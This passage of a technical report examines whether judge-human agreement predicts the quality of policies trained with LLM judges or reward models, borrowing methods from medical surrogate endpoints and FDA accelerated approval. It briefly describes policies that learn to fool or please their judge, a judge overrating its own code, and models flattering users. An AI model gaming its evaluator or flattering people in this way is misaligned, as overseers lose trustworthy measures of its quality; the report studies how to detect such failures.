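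Those thresholds assume that the company knows the true relationship. Schultzberg also simulated companies that estimate it from their logs and tolerate a 5 per cent risk that a release fails to help. The share of releases that failed to help averaged about 3 per cent. But it exceeded 5 per cent with the rules estimated from 20 per cent of logs with 100 past changes and 6 per cent of logs with 400. With the worst rule, 16.8 per cent of releases failed to help.

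Schultzberg tested the rule on real data from the news site Upworthy, using 183 headline changes. Upworthy had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The release threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so the rule released nothing and every headline went to an A/B test. The weak relationship isn't very surprising, since a clear headline isn't necessarily a tempting one, but it shows that a judge can measure something precisely without predicting the outcome well.

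For a team choosing judges, releasing a change corresponds to adopting a new judge based only on its agreement with humans. Running an A/B test corresponds to training a policy with the new judge and comparing it with a policy trained with the old judge.

### The published correlations under IQWiG's rule

A confidence interval for a correlation r from n judges comes from Fisher's transformation:

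z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a margin of ±1.96 / √(n − 3).

The limits for z are then converted back into correlations. The formula assumes independent, roughly normal data, so the intervals below are approximate.

| Comparison | Judges | Correlation | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues, accuracy, DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 | Unclear |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy on HelpSteer3, PPO | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 | Unclear |
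| Lai and colleagues, faithful verdicts on HelpSteer3, PPO | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 | Unclear |
| Malik and colleagues, accuracy, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 | Unclear |
| Malik and colleagues, accuracy, PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 | Unclear |
| The same, without flipped labels | 14 | −0.72 | −0.91 to −0.31 | Not valid |

Nothing in the table counts as valid. Best-of-16 comes closest, with a lower limit just below 0.85. The only definite verdict is against accuracy, for PPO with the 14 reward models trained on normal labels. This verdict deserves some caution because the analysis excluded three reward models after the results were known and depends heavily on three others from a different base model.

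The correlations reported by Frick and colleagues (0.77) and Lai and colleagues (0.37) are compatible, although people often cite the first as evidence that accuracy predicts outcomes and the second as evidence that it doesn't. If the true correlation were the same in both settings, samples this small would produce estimates at least this far apart about a third of the time. The interval for Lai and colleagues includes 0.85, so their experiment doesn't rule out that accuracy is an excellent predictor. Their own measure, the share of verdicts that were correct for the right reason, predicts outcomes much better, but with only seven judges, even a correlation of 0.95 doesn't meet IQWiG's standard.

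The correlation of 0.77 is probably too high, because it is the highest of many. On the human-vote data alone, Frick and colleagues compared seven measures in seven groups of prompts, which gives 49 correlations. If no measure were related to the outcome and the 49 correlations were independent, at least one would reach 0.77 by chance about 31 per cent of the time. The measures overlap a lot, so the real chance is lower, but selecting the highest correlation still inflates the estimate.

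Frick and colleagues describe their correlations as being between rankings, which ignore the size of the differences between scores. The correlation between the published overall accuracies and Arena scores is 0.71, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.93. The correlation between their ranks is 0.67.

### How accurate a reward model would have to be

Those nine pairs of figures are enough to calculate a threshold. The best-fitting line is

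Arena score = 1190 + 4.1 × (accuracy − 61.4),

with accuracy in per cent and a scatter of 13.2 Arena points around the line. One more percentage point of accuracy thus predicts about four more Arena points.

The starting policy, which had no judge, scored 1178. The nearest equivalent of a surrogate threshold effect is the lowest accuracy at which the 95 per cent prediction interval for a new reward model's policy is entirely above 1178. That accuracy is 68.8 per cent. All nine reward models, and every other judge that Frick and colleagues tested, were less accurate than this. The most accurate judge, a combination of several language models, reached 68.6 per cent.

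The threshold applies to a reward model that nobody has yet used for training, and it shows that nine past examples don't justify trusting such a model on its accuracy alone. It doesn't cast doubt on the two Athene policies, because votes show that people clearly preferred them to the starting policy. With an 80 per cent interval, which leaves a 10 per cent risk of ending up below 1178, the threshold drops to 63.3 per cent. Of the nine reward models, only the two Athene models exceed this. Both thresholds treat 1178 as exact, although it has a margin of error of about ten points.

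Developers more often have to choose between two new reward models. The same line can be used to estimate P(Y_A > Y_B | S_A − S_B = d), the probability that the more accurate model leads to the better policy. The uncertainty is larger than for a single model because both policies' outcomes vary around the line.

| Lead in accuracy (percentage points) | Probability that the more accurate reward model trains the better policy (%) |
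|---|---|
| 1 | 58 |
| 3 | 73 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 10 | 93 |

A reward model that leads another by one point in accuracy has only a 58 per cent chance of producing the better trained model. For 90 per cent confidence, the lead must be 7.6 points, and the nine reward models span only 9.9 points from worst to best. For the 95 per cent prediction interval to exclude a tie, the lead must be about 24 points, far more than any gap in the data. A developer who can train with only one of two reward models should still choose the more accurate one, because it is more likely to produce the better model and costs no more to use.

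Noise in the votes explains little of the scatter. The nine policies' Arena scores have a total variance of 304, and the published margins of error imply that about 22 of this comes from vote noise, so the scores' reliability is about 0.93. The accuracies come from a test set of 16,038 votes and are even more reliable. Correcting for vote noise raises the correlation only from 0.71 to 0.73.

However, the margins of error do not include random variation between training runs. Frick and colleagues trained one policy per reward model, and a second run with the same reward model might have scored a few points higher or lower. If much of the scatter comes from this variation, accuracy predicts a reward model's *average* result better than the correlation suggests, but not the result of a single run, which is all most developers can afford.

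### A collapse that the line did not predict

Prediction intervals assume that the scatter is roughly normal, which can fail, as the experiment by Lai and colleagues shows. For six of their seven judges, accuracy on HelpSteer3 has a correlation of 0.81 with the policy's average benchmark score. A line fitted to these six predicts a score of 59.7 for a judge with an accuracy of 74.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 56.9 to 62.6.

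The seventh judge, RRM-32B, had exactly that accuracy, and its policy collapsed during training. Lai and colleagues omit the policy's final score from their results table, but their published correlations imply that they used a value of about 54.8, which is well below the interval and less than a point above the starting policy's 53.9. A team that had tested the other six judges first would have considered RRM-32B a safe choice.

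When the fitted line includes RRM-32B, the scatter more than doubles and the slope becomes indistinguishable from zero, so no accuracy is high enough to put the 95 per cent prediction interval entirely above 53.9. Failures like this may be rare, but a small validation study will either miss them and produce overconfident predictions, or include one and find almost no relationship between accuracy and outcome. Adding a few more ordinary judges would not show how often such failures happen.

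### How many judges a firm answer needs

Developers can't make up for a shortage of judges by reusing the same ones. Wen and colleagues did this to get 90 combinations from ten reward models. If the 90 were independent, their correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n would have an interval of 0.65 to 0.83. Using ten as the sample size, one for each reward model, gives 0.23 to 0.94. The wider interval is probably closer to the truth, because each reward model appears in 18 combinations, and an unusual one would affect all 18.

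The same study includes a measure closer to a developer's actual decision. For each gold judge, the researchers took the most accurate of nine candidate reward models and scored its policy by rank: 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third, and so on. The average score was 0.63 under best-of-n and 0.52 under PPO, compared with an expected 0.31 for a candidate picked at random. Choosing by accuracy was clearly better than guessing, at least among reward models that differed only in label noise.

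The number of judges needed for a verdict under IQWiG's rule depends on the true correlation. The table gives the number, calculated with Fisher's formula, that would produce the correct verdict 80 per cent of the time.

| True correlation | Correct verdict | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Valid | 27 |
| 0.90 | Valid | 172 |
| 0.77 | Unclear | No number gives a firm verdict |
| 0.50 | Not valid | 81 |
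| 0.30 | Not valid | 29 |

If the true correlation is 0.77, even a huge study would only confirm that accuracy is a moderately good surrogate. A team would do better to estimate the threshold, which needs fewer judges, than to keep trying to validate the correlation. With the same slope and scatter as in the nine-model experiment, using 30 reward models would lower the accuracy needed to beat the starting policy from 68.8 to about 65.2 per cent, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 64.7. The lead needed to choose between two reward models with 90 per cent confidence would fall from 7.6 points to 6.2 with 30 reward models, and to 5.8 with an unlimited number.

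Thirty judges therefore seems a sensible target. Frick and colleagues used about 2,000 comparisons per policy. At that rate, 30 policies would need roughly 30,000 human votes, since each vote compares two policies. That is two and a half times as many as they collected. Beyond 30 judges, the money is better spent on training several policies with the same judge, to measure how much of the scatter is due to chance, or on finding a measure of agreement that leaves less scatter.

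## Using a validated relationship on a new judge or model

Suppose a team has trained policies with 30 judges and found that judge-human agreement predicts the policies' quality fairly well. It now wants to pick a judge for a new model without training a policy on every candidate. The old results help only if the new case comes from the same population as the old cases. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption behind a rule learned from past changes, and more data from the old population can't make it true.

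### What has to stay the same

In medicine, predictions based on statin results were badly wrong for torcetrapib, which lowers cholesterol by a different mechanism. For judges, at least six things can differ between the validation study and the new case.

| Condition | A change that could break the relationship | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of judge | Reward models replaced by prompted language models | Different judges make different errors at the same accuracy |
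| Base policy | A stronger model, or one from another family | Razin and colleagues found that the best judge depends on the starting policy |
| Training algorithm | Best-of-n replaced by PPO | For 14 reward models, the correlation went from +0.66 to −0.72 |
| Strength of optimisation | A longer run, or more draws per prompt | Real quality can peak and then fall |
| Prompts | Chat replaced by mathematics | Accuracy on one subject predicts results in another poorly |
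| Outcome | Human votes replaced by a test of honesty | People can prefer a model that flatters them |

The base policy will nearly always have changed, because developers replace their models every few months. Most published judge-swap experiments used policies with eight billion parameters or fewer. A much stronger policy makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its judge has to choose between better answers. A correlation measured on small policies is therefore very weak evidence about a large one.

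The number of training steps is a poor measure of optimisation strength. Two runs of 1,000 steps can move the policy by very different amounts if one uses a higher learning rate. The distance each policy moved from its starting model is a better measure to record. If the new run will move the policy further than any run in the old study did, the validated relationship doesn't cover it.

The mix of prompts matters even when the average result looks fine. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) points out that a medical surrogate may predict benefit reliably in one group of patients and poorly in another, and that analyzing the whole population can hide this difference. Likewise, a judge might be a good guide for programming questions but a bad one for medical advice. If the new product gets more medical questions than the old one, the overall relationship will change even though the judge is the same.

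If all six conditions had to match exactly, no past result would be usable. A reasonable compromise is to train the new base policy with each of three judges from the old study, chosen for low, medium and high agreement. If the results fall well outside the old prediction intervals, the team should discard the old fitted line. Results inside the intervals provide some reassurance, but three points can't rule out a moderate change in the slope.

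### How pooling creates a relationship

Schultzberg shows that pooling all past judge swaps to make up for having few judges can produce a correlation between surrogate and outcome that doesn't exist within any one class of swap. Suppose there are two classes of change, such as small edits to a judge's prompt and replacements of the whole judge model. Within each class, the effects on the surrogate and on the outcome both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, so R² is zero. The classes differ only in their average effect, which is −3 on both measures in one class and +3 on both in the other.

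Pooling adds the spread between the classes, which is 3² = 9, to both variances and to the covariance. The result is

R² = 9² / ((1 + 9) × (1 + 9)) = 81 / 100 = 0.81.

The R² of 0.81 here means only that one class tends to do better than the other on both measures, though the same value would be impressive for a cancer surrogate. It would not help a team choose between two prompt edits. In the experiment by Malik and colleagues, the three reward models with flipped labels influenced the PPO correlation in much the same way.

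A simulation in the same paper has two classes of changes. The evaluation predicts the outcome well in the first, with an R² of 0.72, and predicts almost nothing in the second, with an R² of 0.02. Pooling them gives an R² of 0.27, which describes neither class. A company that tolerated a 5 per cent risk and applied the pooled rule to the second class would release 9.8 per cent of those changes, and 10.6 per cent of the releases would fail to help. A rule learned from the second class alone would send every change to an A/B test.

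Schultzberg advises defining the classes before estimating anything and never pooling across them. A team can catch some mistakes by fitting a separate line to each class and testing whether the slopes differ, and by testing whether the line predicts results held back from the fit. Neither check is sure to find a class that nobody has thought of. In another simulation, a fifth of the changes came from a hidden second class with a weaker relationship. The estimate of R² was nearly right, but 26 per cent of releases failed to help, although the tolerated rate was 10 per cent.

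Keeping classes apart leaves little data in each, as with the 183 Upworthy headline changes. Their pooled R² was only about 0.02, despite precise measurements, and the rule called for an A/B test of every change. Because a pooled figure can mislead in either direction, Schultzberg also divided the changes by the text feature that the new headline added or dropped. This gave ten classes of 9 to 27 changes each. The highest R² in any class was 0.15, and the analysis could not rule out the absence of a relationship in any of them.

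This judge's instructions favoured headlines that gave away the point, but holding back the point may be what gets clicks. The result therefore doesn't show that judges can't predict clicks. A judge instructed to predict them might have done much better, though it would have needed its own validation. A developer who cares about honesty but measures agreement on helpfulness labels has a similar mismatch.

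### Evidence disappears when nobody checks

A team that trusts the validated relationship between agreement and alignment stops collecting the data that could prove it wrong. The team adopts judges with high agreement without training a second policy on the old judge for comparison, and rejects judges with low agreement without training any policy on them. New evidence then comes only from judges with intermediate agreement, where the team is unsure and trains policies to compare them.

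That evidence is nearly useless for checking the confident decisions. Schultzberg proves that, without further assumptions, the remaining experiments are compatible with any failure rate from zero to 100 per cent among the changes released on the evaluation alone.

The paper also simulates a company for which the relationship between evaluation scores and customer outcomes changes partway through. From then on, true gains of more than two points on the evaluation start to make things worse for customers, as they might if developers had learned to please the judge. The company keeps releasing about 19 of every 150 proposed changes. Of these, 31 per cent fail to help, about three times the promised risk. A statistical monitor on the company's remaining A/B tests detects the change in only 1.7 per cent of simulated runs.

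The remedy is to test a random sample of the confident decisions anyway. When the simulated company sent 40 per cent of its would-be releases to an A/B test, it detected the break in 96 per cent of runs, typically within three or four periods. Harmful releases after the break fell from 59 to 23 per run. The sample has to be random because a team that audits only suspicious-looking cases learns nothing about the others.

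The share of decisions to audit depends on how many there are. A company with 19 releases per period can learn a lot from auditing a fraction of them. A developer who changes judges three times a year has too few changes to learn much from a sample, and should probably compare the old and new judge every time.

The same problem can go unnoticed in old records. If a team ran experiments only on changes that had passed an informal check, its log contains a narrow range of results. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the usual noise correction on such a log gives an R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6, so the team would stop experimenting when it had most reason to continue.

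### Accelerated approval and its confirmatory trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run a version of this arrangement, called accelerated approval, since 1992. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease because of its effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", but the company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) notes that Merck credits accelerated approval with bringing its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner.

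Confirmatory trials have often been late. In 2022, 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion date. Congress passed reforms that year that gave FDA new powers. In a draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), FDA says it generally intends to require that the trial has started enrolling patients and has a credible completion date before it approves the drug. It may require full enrolment first if the trial is likely to struggle to recruit or keep patients once the drug is on sale. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that many studies due after approval are still behind schedule or overdue.

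The figures on how often the benefit is confirmed are sobering. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, half of the accelerated approvals granted between 1992 and 2021 became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. HealthDay's *AACR* reports a study by Ian Liu of Harvard Medical School and colleagues that looked at clinical benefit as well as the FDA's decision. It followed 46 cancer approvals for more than five years:

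- 43 per cent showed a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials.
- 63 per cent became regular approvals.
- 22 per cent ended in withdrawal.
- 15 per cent still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years.

About 29 of the 46 therefore became regular approvals although only about 20 had shown a clinical benefit, so at least nine were converted without the evidence that regular approval was supposed to require. Drugs without a confirmed benefit may still work, since a trial can be too small or badly designed to show it. But a regulator had judged the surrogate evidence promising for all 46, and fewer than half had a confirmed benefit years later.

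A recent case is lurbinectedin (Zepzelca), which the FDA approved in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown after earlier chemotherapy, because the drug shrank tumours. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that in the confirmatory trial of 724 people, median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with standard chemotherapy, although Zepzelca caused fewer serious side effects. The FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September 2026.

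Patients take such drugs in the meantime. RAPS's *Study* describes research on three cancer drugs that later failed their confirmatory trials and were withdrawn. Before the withdrawals, more than a quarter of patients with those cancers received one of the drugs instead of standard care. However, the time to withdrawal has fallen, from 9.9 to 3.6 years for approvals granted between 2013 and 2017, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

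For a developer, the most useful part of the FDA's policy is the timing. Once a model trained with a new judge is in the product, the team has moved on to the next one and nobody wants to pay for a comparison. A team can avoid this by starting the comparison run and booking the human raters before it adopts the judge. A team that chooses a judge by agreement and never audits the result is treating the surrogate as final. Al-Faruque quotes researchers who criticise the FDA for doing the same when it grants *regular* approval on surrogates from the start, because this "removes the safety net of confirmatory trials".

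Random audits take less work than confirmatory trials because they cover only a sample of decisions. They can check whether agreement still predicts outcomes in general, but they miss a bad judge outside the sample. If a mistake with one model would be serious, the team should check that model directly.

### Calibrating a judge and testing each policy

Checking a trained policy with people alone is expensive. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, combine a cheap judge with a small number of trusted labels, and test separately for each policy whether the combination still works. The recommended version has four steps:

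1. The judge scores all of the starting policy's answers, and a trusted source labels a small share of them.
2. A fitted curve converts the judge's score, together with the answer's length, into the label to expect.
3. The judge scores answers from a new policy, and the same curve converts those scores.
4. The trusted source labels 50 to 200 of the new policy's answers. If the average of (label − prediction) is clearly different from zero, the curve doesn't fit this policy.

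When a policy fails the test, the team can fit a new curve to that policy's labels or decline to report a score for it. The method only needs its errors to average to zero, whereas Prentice's criterion requires the judge to capture everything about quality.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the source of trusted labels. They compared five policies: a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a second run of the same model, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a model instructed to be unhelpful. With trusted labels on 5 per cent of the answers, the method ordered 99 per cent of policy pairs correctly and cost $4.05, compared with $55 for labelling every answer.

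Averaged over all sample sizes and labelling rates, ranking accuracy was 94 per cent with calibration and 91 per cent with the judge's raw scores. This gain is modest, and four of the ten policy pairs included the unhelpful policy, which should be easy to rank. Calibration improved the uncertainty estimates much more. About 95 per cent of the calibrated confidence intervals contained the true value, as they should, while none of the intervals from the raw scores did.

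Three policies passed the test. The unhelpful one failed because the calibrated judge overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan write that the ranking was still valid, because the policy's corrected score of about 0.48 was well below the other policies' 0.75. But adding back the 0.31 gives an uncorrected score of about 0.79, which would have ranked the deliberately unhelpful policy first. One of these figures may be mislabelled. If not, the test detected an error that would have changed the ranking.

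The method has several limits that matter for trained policies:

- GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so the results show that a small model can imitate a large one after calibration. They don't show that either agrees with people.
- The test checks only the average. A judge that overrates flattering answers and underrates blunt ones can pass if the two errors cancel. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking separate bands of scores when this matters.
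- The curve says nothing about scores higher than any in the labelled sample, and a policy that trains on a judge's scores will tend to produce exactly those. They treat more than 5 per cent of scores outside the range as a warning sign.
- A calibration can go out of date, so the test needs repeating with fresh labels.
- Judging one's own work causes trouble. GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065, and they advise against letting a model judge itself without running the test.

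A pass with few labels is also weak evidence. If the difference between label and prediction has a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error on its average is 0.055 with 50 labels and 0.028 with 200. Two policies that differ by 0.03 could both pass and still be ranked in the wrong order.

The biggest gap is that no policy in the benchmark had learned from the judge. Different prompts and model sizes change a policy's style more or less by accident, while training pushes it towards whatever the judge overrates. We should expect more failures after such training, so the test is more necessary but its success rate in the benchmark is less informative. The test also needs answers from an existing policy, so it can't help choose among judges before a pilot run and belongs in the audit afterwards.

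### A procedure for choosing a judge

The cheap checks come first, so that only a few judges reach the expensive ones.

1. Measure each candidate's agreement with people, on prompts like those in the planned training. Reject judges that are clearly worse than the rest or barely beat a trivial rule, such as always preferring the longer answer. Don't use small differences to rank the others.
2. Have each remaining judge score eight of the policy's own answers to each of a few hundred prompts. Count the ties, and score some answers twice. If two scores for the same answer differ as much as scores for different answers, most of the spread is noise.
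3. Read the judge's reasons for about 50 correct verdicts. A reward model gives no reasons, but the team can rewrite some good answers without their lists and headings and see whether the reward model still prefers them.
4. Train a short pilot with each of the two or three best candidates. Change nothing but the judge, and do at least two runs per judge to see how much results vary by chance.
5. Have people rate a random sample of answers from each trained policy without knowing which judge trained it. Compare their ratings with what the judge's calibrated scores predict.
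6. Continue training with the winner and repeat the audit at regular intervals. Stop when the judge's score keeps rising and the human ratings no longer follow. Decide in advance how large a gap ends the run.

The last step is necessary because a short pilot can't reveal a failure that appears late in training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained for at least 700 steps before they found the outputs that fooled the gold judge.

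### A choice between two judges, with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. A team wants to train a customer-support model with GRPO. It measures the share of answers that people rate as correct and honest, which is 62 per cent for the starting policy. It has three candidate judges, all prompted language models. Judge C agrees with people on 66 per cent of pairs, compared with 64 per cent for always choosing the longer answer, so the team drops C. The table shows the results for the other two, with 400 human ratings of each judge's pilot policies.

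| Invented result | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people (%) | 84 | 81 |
| Tied pairs among the policy's own answers (%) | 58 | 22 |
| Wrong reasons in 50 correct verdicts | 19 | 9 |
| Good answers after the pilot, predicted from the judge's scores (%) | 75 | 74 |
| Good answers after the pilot, according to people (%) | 64 | 73 |

A's agreement with humans is three points higher than B's. The line through the nine reward models in Frick and colleagues' experiment would give A a 73 per cent chance of training the better policy with that lead. But that experiment used reward models and trained with DPO, so the team treats the figure as weak evidence and runs both pilots.

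According to the human ratings, B's policies give nine percentage points more good answers than A's, with a margin of error of about six points. The two runs with each judge were within two points of each other, so luck in training probably doesn't explain the difference. Both judges predict about 75 per cent, so their scores alone would not have revealed it. With this many labels, a gap of up to about six points between prediction and rating could be chance. A's gap is 11 points and B's is one, so the team chooses B.

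It continues training with B and has people rate 400 new answers every 200 steps. Before starting, it decides to stop if the gap exceeds eight points. This threshold is slightly larger than the margin of error because repeated checks give more chances of a false alarm.

| Training steps (invented) | Predicted from judge B's scores (%) | According to people (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 74 | 73 | 1 |
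| 400 | 79 | 77 | 2 |
| 600 | 83 | 80 | 3 |
| 800 | 90 | 76 | 14 |

The team stops at step 800 and goes back to the version from step 600. The fall in human ratings from 80 to 76 per cent could be chance, so a team that watched only those ratings might have continued. The 14-point gap is much harder to attribute to chance. The team should now read the answers that the judge scored highly and people did not, because they probably share a flaw that the team can train the next version of the judge to catch.

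The exercise takes about 2,400 human ratings, including 400 on the starting policy to calibrate the judges. The team adds both judges, A and B, to its records. If it kept only the winners, its next estimate of how well agreement predicts outcomes would be based on judges that had already been selected.
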